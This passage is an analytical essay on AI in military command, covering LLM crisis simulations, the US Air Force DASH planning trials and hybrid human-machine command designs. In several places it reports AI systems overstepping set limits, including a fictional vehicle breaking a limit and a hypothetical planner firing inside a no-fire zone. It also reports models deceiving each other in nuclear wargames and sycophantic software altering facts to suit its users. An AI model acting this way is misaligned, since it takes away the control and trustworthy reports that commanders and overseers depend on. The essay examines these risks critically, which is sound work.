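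Sparrow and Henschke find the moral case for minotaurs strong, because faster and more accurate targeting would save soldiers from the enemy and from friendly fire. They also take two objections seriously. A machine that sends people into battle may treat them as mere tools, and it holds power over them without being able to justify its decisions to them. But human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, often without explaining themselves, and soldiers accept this when they enlist. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with letting a machine send people to their deaths. They point out that anyone who shares this feeling will struggle to defend autonomous weapons, because it is hard to see why machines should be allowed to kill people but not to give them orders.

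An AI general is further off. Sparrow and Henschke think that machines would already be better than humans at directing operations if simulations represented weapons, terrain and local populations accurately enough.

### Does a good decision need a self?

These forecasts rest on the philosophical claim that command is a job, and that whatever does the job well is fit to do it. If a system reliably makes decisions that serve an army's aims, it doesn't matter whether the system wants or is aware of anything. Having a self may even make the decisions worse, since human commanders get tired, frightened and vain, and often refuse to admit how little they know.

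The argument counters some writers' claim that a machine without a self must decide badly. It covers only the choice of means, since people still have to set the aims. It also doesn't address the objection that a person must be accountable for each death, because that objection doesn't depend on how good the decision was.

The standard example of human subjectivity interfering with command is the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft as a threat and deciding to fire. His missiles killed all 290 people on board.

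The Aegis system on the Vincennes recorded what its sensors detected, and Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry compared the recordings with the crew's accounts. Several men remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship and picking up speed. The recordings showed it climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. Shortly before the launch, the crew reported its altitude as about 7,800 feet, but the data showed about 12,000 feet. Its transponder had been sending a code of the type civilian aircraft use. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part. It called the crew's error "scenario fulfillment", meaning that they expected an attack and fitted the evidence to it.

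The system's data were good, and the crew misread them partly because of the display. The large screens in front of the officers did not show altitude. A crewman had to read it as a number on a small screen and compare it with earlier numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The crew also picked up a military transponder code, which the inquiry thought might have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate, did not make the same mistake and judged that the aircraft was no threat.

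Whether a machine in command would have spared the airliner depends on its rule for firing. If the rule was to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that approached from Iran and did not answer warnings, the machine would have fired too, even without panic. If the rule also required a descent or some other sign of attack, it would have held fire. Rogers did not overrule Aegis, which had not advised him to hold fire. The case is a good reason to have software alert a crew that reports a climbing aircraft as descending, but a weaker reason to let the software decide whether to fire.

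In 1983, by contrast, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. We can't tell from one case of each kind which mistake is more common.

### A commander with an adjustable personality

The experimental Chinese "AI commander" looks like an attempt to engineer the self that command might need. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a team at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defence University had built it. The team gave it a personality that users of the simulation could adjust. By default it was an experienced and brilliant strategist who stayed calm and did not decide on impulse. The team also limited its memory so that it would forget, as a person does, discarding some of what it had learned when the memory was full.

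This imitates a style of command. Making the commander bolder might mean that it fires at a probability of 0.70 instead of waiting for 0.80, but it would have nothing new at stake, and its users could change it back. Limiting its memory doesn't give it anything to lose either, because the designers can restore whatever it forgets. An imitation is enough for simulated battles. Still, the designers made the commander more human by making it forget, which fits Gerras and Hill's view that much of what separates us from machines is weakness.

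Giving a model a personality may not change its decisions much. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues told language models to play people with various backgrounds and attitudes. Even extreme descriptions such as "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what the simulated teams chose. The Chinese system works differently and the models are old, so this result is only a warning that a machine may not behave as its personality label suggests.

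### Language models in simulated crises

Lamparth and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models make the same decisions as experts. They recruited 214 national-security experts to play, in teams, the American side of a fictional crisis with China. They then gave the same crisis to OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. The models either decided for a whole team directly or first simulated a discussion among its members.

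The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, and how aggressive they were depended on the model and on whether it had simulated a discussion first. The simulated discussions were poor, with the players agreeing far too readily. That would be a serious fault in a staff, because discussions are held partly to find out who disagrees.

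In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight fictional countries choosing diplomatic and military actions over fourteen turns. In each simulation, the same model ran all eight countries. The researchers tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the scenario began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. The study also had no human players, so it does not show whether people would have escalated less.

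In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models reasoned at length about credibility and deception, and sometimes deceived each other without being instructed to. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model surrendered, although the rules allowed it. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end, but became far more aggressive when it faced a known deadline.

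Payne's models could clearly work out what an opponent might be thinking, which some critics say machines cannot do. Their readiness to use nuclear weapons is harder to interpret, because there was no human comparison group here either and there were only 21 games. The models may also have correctly treated the crisis as a game in which nobody would die. But the result counts against the argument that machines decide better because they feel no fear, since fear of nuclear war is probably one of the main things that has prevented one.

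These three studies measure how violent a decision was, or how far it differed from what experts did, but not whether it was good. If a model escalates more than experts do, the model may be reckless, or the experts may be too cautious for that crisis. The crises are hypothetical, so there is no known right answer to check the decisions against.

### Machine plans in the Air Force trials

The US Air Force has measured something closer to quality. In its DASH experiments, which began in June 2025, it gives battle-management problems to serving personnel and to software, and compares their speed and their plans. In the first experiment, decisions took about a seventh of the usual time, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory told Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*. The next two provide more detail:

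| | DASH 2 (2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Time, people** | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| **Time, software** | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| **Plans that would work, people** | Official account: accuracy similar to the software's | 48% |
| **Plans that would work, software** | Not all of them | 97% for the best tool |

The DASH 2 timing figures come from Major General Robert Claude, who said that the software wrote ten courses of action and the human team wrote three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster. Claude's numbers give the same ratio for the time per plan, which was 0.8 seconds for the software and 320 seconds for the people. The software finished its full set of plans 120 times faster than the people finished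 theirs.

Claude warned that some of the machine's plans would not work and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The Department of War's official account is that the software was about as accurate as people were. Both statements can be true, because people also write plans that fail. The department adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case. At 70%, an officer who receives ten plans should expect three invalid ones and has to identify them.

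DASH 3 produced the most striking result in favor of machine planners. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the software, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports for the Air Force, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human plans. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false statements made up by a model).

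Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, explained the limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the personnel under stress and given them problems outside their usual training. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The personnel worked with unclassified substitutes for the classified networks and data they normally use. Everyone received about twenty pages of documents beforehand, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered them. The company behind the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could process.

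Some of these conditions would also occur in war, where stress and unfamiliar problems are normal and a planner that remembers twenty pages perfectly has a real advantage. The careful preparation of the data is less realistic, because a company would not have time to clean up the spreadsheets during a war. The simulation also did not fully include weather, and the organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand.

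The comparison also sets the best of several tools against a typical result for people. The fair opponent for the best software would be the best human team, whose score the Air Force accounts do not give. And 48% sounds worse than it may be in practice, because a staff needs only one good plan. If a team writes three, each with a 48% chance of being viable, the probability that at least one works is

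1 − 0.52³ ≈ 0.86.

This assumes that the plans fail independently. One team's plans probably share some mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. The team must also recognise the good plan. The software has the advantage on both counts, but its lead over a human staff may be smaller than the gap between 48 and 97.

Even a tool that wrote perfect plans in this experiment would not be commanding. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of thirteen steps towards a plan that units can carry out. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. He intends them as components of a larger system in which people make the final decisions. A plan rated "viable and tactically valid" could work, but the rating does not show whether it is worth carrying out. The Air Force both graded the plans and is developing the system that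 such tools would join.

The Air Force ran further experiments in 2026. In May it tried combining several AI tools in one event, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a trial announced that September, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and researchers measured the crew's workload. The trial was also meant to show that software from competing companies could run on a government-owned platform. These experiments are useful for deciding what software to buy, but they don't show whether the machines' plans have improved. DASH 3 still seems to be the best public comparison between machine and human planners, and it is more than a year old.

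### What no simulation has tested

No public trial seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 against experienced commanders. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that a model like it would do much better than those in the early crisis simulations, but skill at puzzles may not carry over to war.

Even with better models, the existing designs leave out most of what a commander does. A DASH problem lasts about an hour, while a campaign lasts for months and its aims may change. No published trial has had a machine planner direct a large force for months against opponents who had studied the software and were trying to deceive it. No trial has shown whether soldiers would obey a machine that kept sending their friends into danger, and Minotaur teams depend on that obedience. Warehouse workers' obedience to machines doesn't show that soldiers would obey them, because warehouse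 workers aren't asked to risk being shot.

Better wargames could fill some of these gaps. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform wargames. An AI that played the enemy could give planners far more practice than human opponents have time for. But if the same kind of model plays both sides, it may fail to exploit the mistakes it would make itself.

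Machine planners could instead be tested on real wars, because we know how those turned out, but language models have been trained on accounts of them. A model that advises Kennedy to blockade Cuba in 1962 may be showing good judgement, or it may be repeating what he did. Researchers can change the names and the map, but a thorough disguise also changes the case, so the historical outcome no longer shows which answer is right.

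## How hybrid command divides the work between commander and machine

Colonel Ohlund, who directs the Air Force trials, wants the trials' planning software to serve a system in which people make the final decisions. Advocates of hybrid command think this avoids the choice between a slow commander and a machine without a self. The machine contributes speed and breadth, since it can read every report and compare hundreds of options, while the person contributes aims, judgement and responsibility. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose this division in a handbook chapter, *SYNTHComm* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), in which human intent and accountability stay primary while AI supplies "speed, scale, and adaptive inference".

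Hybrid command gives a person the parts of command that require aims and responsibility, because a machine has no aims and can't be responsible. Whether this succeeds depends on how much of the work the person still does, which varies widely between designs.

### Centaurs at the chessboard

The defense analyst Paul Scharre popularised the word "centaur" for teams in which a person directs the machine. The idea came from chess. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier, according to his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*. With computers they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included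 grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the player's strength.

Then the engines improved, and one running on a phone can now beat the world champion. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, nearly all games between leading players end in draws, so it is hard to show that the human player adds anything.

Chess is evidence for human-machine teams, or "centaurs", only while the person's judgement improves on the engine's. The person has nothing else to contribute, because the rules set the aim and nobody has to take responsibility for losses. A commander's judgement may stay useful for longer, because war has no complete rules for an engine to master. But if it stops being useful, the commander will still have to set the aim and take responsibility, and the history of chess teams is no evidence of how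 well a person does that alongside a much stronger machine.

### A bridge, and three ways to share the work

An invented operation will help compare the designs. A brigade has orders to hold a river for 48 hours while the people of a nearby town escape. An armoured column is approaching the only bridge. Engineers can blow up the bridge at any time, but about a thousand people still have to cross from the far bank.

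*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, the Chinese review, divides such work into three modes according to how uncertain the task is. Human-led decisions suit open-ended problems, such as how long to keep the bridge open, where people have to set the aim and define the question. Machine-led decisions suit tasks with a fixed procedure, such as assigning trucks to ammunition loads, and people step in only when something complicated happens. In the collaborative mode, people and machines consult as equals because each has strengths the other lacks. They might choose the artillery positions this way.

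The modes work best if each task stays in its category, but an enemy's actions can change which category a task belongs in. For example, assigning trucks is routine until drones start attacking them. Somebody then has to notice that the machine should no longer lead. The review lists reallocating tasks during an operation among the problems researchers have yet to solve.

### Who plans and who carries out the plan

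PLA Daily divided the work by function when it wrote that "humans plan and AI executes". At the bridge, the commander and her staff would plan to hold the near bank, keep the bridge open until the last civilians are across, and then destroy it. The software would turn that plan into orders for each battery and update them as the column moved.

In principle, the commander keeps subjectivity in all three senses, because she has judged the situation, cares how it ends, and answers for the plan. But no plan covers everything. If a bus breaks down on the bridge as the first tanks arrive, the plan doesn't specify how long the software should wait. The software can stop and ask her, which takes time she may not have, or it can choose, and so do some of the planning itself. The design fails when the software makes so many of these choices that her plan decides very little.

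The reverse arrangement, in which the machine proposes and a person selects, is closer to what armies are building. The US Army is experimenting with COA-GPT, a program that writes courses of action. It is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Such a program might offer our commander three plans: blow up the bridge now, blow it up at dusk, or attack across it. She might then choose the second plan and sign the order.

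Her signature makes her responsible, and she still has everything at stake, but she gives up one part of judgement, which is working out what the options are. Suppose fishing boats two kilometres upstream could carry the civilians, so that the engineers could destroy the bridge at once. An officer who started from a blank map might have asked about boats. But if the boats aren't in the software's data, they won't be in its plans, and nothing about the three plans on her screen will suggest that a fourth is missing.

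Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, divides the work more finely in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (Hinote, 2024). He presents this division as a set of hypotheses and expects some to be wrong.

| Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|
| A person | Whether to go to war; whether to use lethal force and under what rules; whether to stop early; whether the software is misbehaving |
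| Person and machine together | Which strategy or tactic to use; whether to adopt a change of plan |
| The machine, with a human veto | What counts as a target; which weapon to use on it |
| The machine | Whether conditions have changed; what changes to suggest |

Saying that the commander and the machine decide together does not specify what happens when they disagree. If the commander can overrule the machine, the decision is hers and the machine is an adviser. If neither can act without the other, the machine can veto her decisions, which no army is likely to accept.

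The top and bottom rows also depend on each other. The machine detects changes in conditions, and the commander recognises when the machine has gone wrong, which she can only do if she knows the conditions. If a crowd of civilians turns back towards the far bank and the software misses it, a commander who relies on the software to report such changes will miss it too.

### Strategy for people, tactics for machines

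Dividing the work by level means the commander doesn't have to check everything. Political leaders and generals decide what the war is for and where to fight, and machines handle the engagements. Many Chinese writers in the CNA survey favored something like this, with looser human control in tactical combat. At the river, people would decide that the brigade must gain 48 hours, and software would decide which gun fires at which vehicle.

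Hinote uses a defense of Taiwan as an example. The president decides on war and sets the objectives and constraints, and every level below the president has software. The defense secretary's staff enter the objectives and constraints into software that allocates forces around the world. Regional commanders have software that assigns the forces to bases, a task force has software that ranks targets, and the combat units have software that moves their launchers into position.

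He also gives an example of what could go wrong at most of these levels. Units may receive deployment orders that they can't carry out, or the software may send them to bases that cyber attacks have shut down. In another example, a commander receives far fewer forces than anyone had simulated, and the software spreads them over many objectives instead of concentrating on the most important. The software was only supposed to distribute forces, but this last error concerns strategy, because the forces no longer follow the priorities that someone at headquarters set.

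This design leaves the aims of the war, and responsibility for starting it, with the people at the top. It takes judgement away from the officers nearest the fighting, who also have the most at stake. Its main weakness is that it assumes tactical choices have only tactical consequences. The software would process a shell aimed at a bridge full of refugees as one of hundreds of fire missions, but that shell could lead a government's allies to abandon it.

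In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton describes a slower way in which tactics can take over strategy. Software works with what it can count, which includes destroyed tanks but not the panic a surprise move causes in an enemy commander. Layton therefore expects the machine half of a team to favor positional warfare, in which each side tries to wear the other down from good defensive ground. At the river, such software might choose a two-day fight with the column at the bridge when a raid on the column's fuel trucks would have turned it back.

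Layton suggests that Ukraine's turn to positional warfare in 2023 may have been partly due to Delta, its battlefield software, though he calls this unprovable. Minefields, drones and ammunition shortages are more obvious explanations. A preference for attrition also isn't inherent in machines. If engineers scored the software on hours gained instead of tanks destroyed, it would produce a different style of fighting. Layton himself regards the weight given to the human and the machine as a choice for designers. If so, strategists can't leave tactics to the software and attend only to strategy, because the software's scoring has to reflect their strategy.

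### The neocentaur

In their Modern War Institute article, William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College also organise their "neocentaur" by level. They match the kind of AI to the level of war and even to the section of the staff, rather than simply putting people at the top and machines at the bottom.

At the strategic level, *Human Subjectivity and AI Command Systems* proposes pairing people with "hybrid" AI, which combines generative models with symbolic programs that apply explicit rules. The paper argues that the greatest risk is at corps and division headquarters, where staff must respond to the day's fighting while thinking creatively about what comes next. One division operations officer quoted in the paper said that in a crisis it is often easier "to edit than create". The paper recommends deterministic software, which always returns the same output for the same input,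 for the fires and intelligence sections. It recommends shielding planning and supply teams from purely generative plan-writing tools, which it predicts would suppress new ideas. Small units need AI to help them understand the fight, but ground robots still can't move like infantry.

Our brigade might therefore use a rule-based program to calculate how long its shells will last and how soon the charges on the bridge will be ready. The staff would use those figures to decide when to blow the bridge. This keeps judgement with the staff and gives the machine work that an engineer can check. Deterministic software can still be wrong. If its map marks a shallow ford as impassable, it will leave the ford undefended every time. Because the error is consistent, a tester can reproduce and correct it.

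Barry and Wilcox use "minotaur drift" for the gradual transfer of authority to a machine that people were supposed to direct. They want leaders to prevent it at the strategic level but would permit it lower down "by deliberate fiat". Under the neocentaur, then, a person need not make the decisions below the strategic level, as long as somebody chose to let the machine direct people there.

### Setting limits in advance

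Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that human approval usually comes too late. By the time a person is asked to approve a strike, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. If software has moved the brigade's guns out of range of the far bank, the commander's approval can't restore the option of firing on it. Asking her to approve every earlier step would lose the speed that makes the software attractive, so they want her intent built into the software from the start.

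At the river, the commander would state the purpose, which is to get the civilians across and then deny the enemy the bridge. She would leave the rest to the software, subject to these limits: no fire within 300 metres of the evacuation road, no demolition while anyone is on the bridge, and a report to her if ammunition falls below 40%.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases the same idea on mission command. The usual standard for autonomous weapons, meaningful human control, calls for a person who watches the system and can intervene. Hepworth and colleagues object that this requires a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and that it wastes the machine's autonomy. They would treat the machine more like a subordinate who knows the purpose and limits of the task. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from Kate Devitt, who proposed in 2023 that commanders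 write something like the directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they later can't speak for themselves. The comparison suits a commander cut off by jamming, but it fits less well when she is able to decide and the system doesn't wait for her.

Annett and Giordano also describe their version mathematically. They sort a system's behaviour by frequency f, or how quickly it changes. The commander's intent changes slowly, while a reaction to incoming fire changes fast. A(f) is the system's behaviour at each frequency, and W(f) is a weighting that encodes priorities and acceptable risk. Applying W to A gives S(f), the behaviour the system actually shows. A stereo equaliser does something similar when it turns down the treble.

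The model is still preliminary, and its formula has trouble with prohibitions. If W multiplies A, a weight of 0.1 reduces a tendency to a tenth of its strength, but a ban on shelling the evacuation road has to reduce it to zero. Setting the weight to zero for all fast reactions would enforce the ban, but it would also stop the guns from moving when the enemy fires at them. The ban depends on where the shell lands, which has no particular frequency. Annett and Giordano say intent should also include "structured constraints", which could contain the ban, but then the constraints would enforce it rather than the spectrum.

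Annett and Giordano have also changed the human's role between versions of their model, so an army adopting it would need to know which version it was getting. In 2025 they required immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. In April 2026, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) kept mandatory checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation, along with decision logs that others could audit. The May article for Breaking Defense calls the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong".

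In the May version, the commander still sets the aims and exercises judgement before the operation starts, but she gives up judgement at the moment of action. She still cares what happens, but if she never sees a particular shot, she won't feel the reluctance that could have made her realise she had set the limits badly. She also shares authority with whoever translates her words into weights. An engineer might turn "Avoid harm to the evacuees" into a 300-metre zone, which may be too small for heavy shells. Annett and Giordano accept that authority shifts to "the design and calibration of decision environments", and want responsibility to extend to the people who do that work.

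Even the statement of intent may not come entirely from the commander. In an exercise described in Small Wars Journal, staff used an AI model to help write intelligence and executive summaries, which grew from about three pages to an average of 20 and included an updated commander's intent. The model may have only restated what the commander had said, but if it added anything, it helped set the limits that were supposed to convey human purposes to the machine.

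### When a limit gets in the way

A good subordinate stays within set limits but recognizes when they no longer serve the purpose. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify him and recommend a course of action. Slowing down to raise less dust adds 2–3%, which is within the vehicle's authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it wasn't delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway through it.

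Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's behaviour as disciplined initiative, and a sensible lieutenant would have done the same. But the vehicle also went past a limit because its software calculated that the mission mattered more. That did little harm here. Suppose instead that tanks shelter beside the evacuation road at our river while jamming has cut off the commander. The software calculates that shelling them would save more civilians than it would kill, and it fires inside the 300-metre zone. By the time the commander can review that decision, it is too late to protect the people on the road.

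Design in advance therefore requires a machine that reliably stays within its authority, which capable models don't necessarily do. In civilian tests, AI agents have sometimes gone beyond what they were allowed to do to finish a task. These failures don't show that every military system will fail, but an army has far less control over a battlefield than testers have over a test.

The word "reliably" sets a demanding standard because a machine that acts quickly makes many decisions. If the software at the river oversteps once in every thousand decisions and makes 500 decisions in 48 hours, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, assuming the decisions are independent. If the enemy learns what causes it to overstep, the risk will be higher.

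The commander could set some limits that the software may stretch and others that it may never break. It might be allowed to extend a time limit by 10% when it lost contact, for example, but never to fire near the road. A separate program could then block any fire mission with coordinates inside the no-fire zone around the road, whatever the planner recommended. This is probably the best protection available, and it works for limits that someone can express as a place, a time or a quantity. It can't enforce an instruction like "stay within my intent", and it would also block the shot in the rare case where firing near the road was the only way to save the people on it.

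Armies let human subordinates break rules in such cases partly because a lieutenant who disobeys risks a court martial, so he is likely to do it only when he is very sure. A machine risks nothing by disobeying, which makes its lack of a stake in the outcome a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

Hinote hopes that people can catch the errors as they happen. He wants officers "inside the loop", trained to see when the software departs from the commander's intent and to adjust it while the battle continues. He describes a case where the software helps. Two subordinate headquarters lose contact with their superior, both think they are in charge, and they send a unit conflicting calls for fire. The unit's software rejects both calls, which prompts the headquarters to sort out which has priority. This is a good safeguard against a confusion that the designers foresaw.

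Officers have fewer choices when an error is unforeseen. Hinote thinks switching the software off and returning to human command would be unacceptable because the unit would become too slow. That may be true in a fast battle, but if the commander can't risk stopping a system that has exceeded its authority, she has lost much of her authority over it.

### Criticising each other's plans

In a hybrid, the commander and the machine can also criticise each other's plans. The collaborative mode in the Chinese review, in which people and machines consult, is closer to this than Barry and Wilcox's neocentaur. Barry and Wilcox don't describe the neocentaur this way, but they do want more experiments on how staffs should check what AI produces.

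The night before the column arrives, the commander sketches her own plan without looking at the machine's, so that its plan doesn't become her starting point. The machine drafts another. Each then checks the other's plan for faults. The machine shows that her reserve would reach the ford an hour too late. She notices that the machine's plan assumes all the civilians will reach the bridge by noon, which is unrealistic because families will need longer to pack. She then revises her plan and makes the decision.

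How much a commander's criticism improves the machine's plans depends on how much her mistakes differ from the machine's. Suppose she misses a serious fault in a plan 30% of the time and the machine misses one 20% of the time. If they miss faults independently, both miss the fault in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases. But if she misses every fault that the machine misses, both miss it 20% of the time, and her criticism adds nothing. An officer who learned to plan by studying the machine's plans would therefore be a poor critic of them, even if she had become a better planner, because she would tend to miss the same faults.

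Mutual criticism uses more of the commander's judgement than any of the other designs, because she has to produce a plan and defend it. She also remains responsible for the choice. However, exchanging criticism with the software takes time. A staff can do it the evening before a battle, but nobody could do it in the sixty seconds that Rostova had.

Hybrid command also fails if either side gives way too easily. The language models that Lamparth and colleagues used to simulate staff discussions agreed with each other far too readily. Liu Zhen (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that PLA Daily's warning about flattering models includes software that alters facts to suit its users' biases. If the software withdraws its objection about the reserve as soon as the commander repeats herself, she will be more confident going into battle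 but no better prepared.

### A model of the commander

A commander could give the machine a record of her own decisions to follow, instead of limits or arguments. In April 2026, news outlets described a Chinese system that appears to do some of this. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology led the research, which appeared in the journal *Command Control and Simulation* on 12 March.

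The system serves a battalion headquarters as a digital chief of staff. It combines a language model with live battlefield data to look for missing information that the mission depends on. The researchers compared it with five military experts, averaging 12 years' service, in a simulated beach landing. When an enemy armoured battalion moved, the system flagged that the location of the enemy's reserves was unknown, so an ambush was possible.

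The reports differ on what the AI system did next. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, which credits the South China Morning Post, says the system recommended sending reconnaissance units. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) says it assigned the units itself. If it recommended them, it is a decision-support system, but if it assigned them and nobody else decided, that step was machine command.

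The headline figure is also ambiguous because the reports describe it both as acting 43% faster, which would cut a ten-minute decision cycle to 7.0 minutes, and as a 43% shorter cycle, which would cut it to 5.7 minutes. Neither measures how good the decisions were. The system also recalled vital data with more than 90% accuracy under jamming, which is useful but measures memory rather than the quality of decisions.

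The connection with a particular commander comes from a limitation that the developers call the "cold start" problem. If a commander is new or has no recorded decisions, the system has no reference point to follow, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*. None of these reports says that the developers trained the system on one commander alone.

In Hinote's fuller version, the commander trains her algorithms through thousands of simulations until they become an extension of her, then sends copies to her subordinates. He thinks the copies would convey what she wants far better than a written order. Our brigade commander might have fought the river battle many times in simulation, and the model would have learned that she keeps bridges open longer than doctrine advises. If jamming cut off one of her battalions, that battalion's copy would recommend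 what she would probably have done.

This preserves her judgement, but only as it was when she trained the model. If she lost a company yesterday because she held a bridge too long, she may decide differently today, but the model won't change until somebody retrains it. The model may also preserve her faults. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that the designers of the 2024 laboratory "virtual commander" deliberately copied human faults. The Chinese battalion system depends heavily on historical data, La República notes, so it may struggle in a situation without precedent, which is when a subordinate most needs advice.

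The copies also change what the subordinate contributes, since he may hesitate to trust what he sees when it conflicts with the output of a model of his commander. An enemy who captured a copy could rehearse deceptions against it, as he could with any captured planner, and could also learn what that particular general tends to believe.

If the commander is killed on the first day, the copies can go on recommending what she would have ordered. Her successor has no record for the software to follow, so the battalions may find the copies' advice more useful than his. Her judgement would still partly influence the battle, but she would have no stake in the result and could not be held responsible for it.

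## Whether the human in a hybrid command really decides

Every design for hybrid command leaves a person with something to decide, but critics say she may be the decision-maker mostly in name. The machine selects what she sees and which options she compares. It also sets a pace that leaves her little time to think, and once it has been right often enough, she stops checking for errors. In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano describe how operators keep their authority as the system takes on more of the work, while the way it ranks and frames information partly determines what they decide.

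A commentary in The Jerusalem Post on AI in Ukraine and in Israel's recent wars takes the opposite view, that the commander "remains the sole decision-maker" and has a more demanding job than before. It argues that AI frees commanders to weigh risks and priorities, but that they must do this in ever shorter decision cycles. If software saves a headquarters an hour, though, the commander can spend that hour thinking or the army can use it to attack more targets, but not both.

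The two sides also mean different things by deciding. Pressing the button isn't enough, since an officer who approves everything on the screen presses it too. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that she approves without checking. If the machine is right 98% of the time and she approves 98% of its recommendations, she may be checking them very well. A more useful test is whether she would have rejected a recommendation if it had been bad. An army could find out by slipping known errors into an exercise and counting how many she catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by showing fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens.

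### What reaches the commander's screen

According to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Annett and Giordano call AI systems "epistemic actors", meaning that they shape what other people know. The systems determine which data count as valuable, then present commanders with "actionable options". In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, they set out five levels of autonomy and the effect of each on human judgement. At the first level, the system gathers data and makes recommendations, and the main risk is overconfidence in them. At the second, it ranks options and predicts outcomes, which shapes the officer's view before she starts to deliberate. The machine does not carry out anything itself until the third level. On this account, a commander who is fully in the loop can still lose part of the decision to software that has no power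 to act.

The effect of framing, at least, has strong experimental support. Wood and colleagues cite a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman as a reason to worry about decision-support systems. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose the first, although the outcomes were the same. A commander might therefore choose differently depending on whether a system reports how many soldiers will survive or how many will die. Human staff also frame their briefings, and a commander who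 knows about the effect can ask for both versions.

The same software may also report the results. Annett and Giordano warn of a loop in which commanders infer the outcome of a decision from the data system that informed it. Suppose a planner marks a civilian truck as military and the brigade destroys it. If the software that examines the drone footage uses the same recognition model, it reports that a military vehicle was destroyed. The mistake then improves the planner's record and misleads a careful commander who checks that record before trusting the planner.

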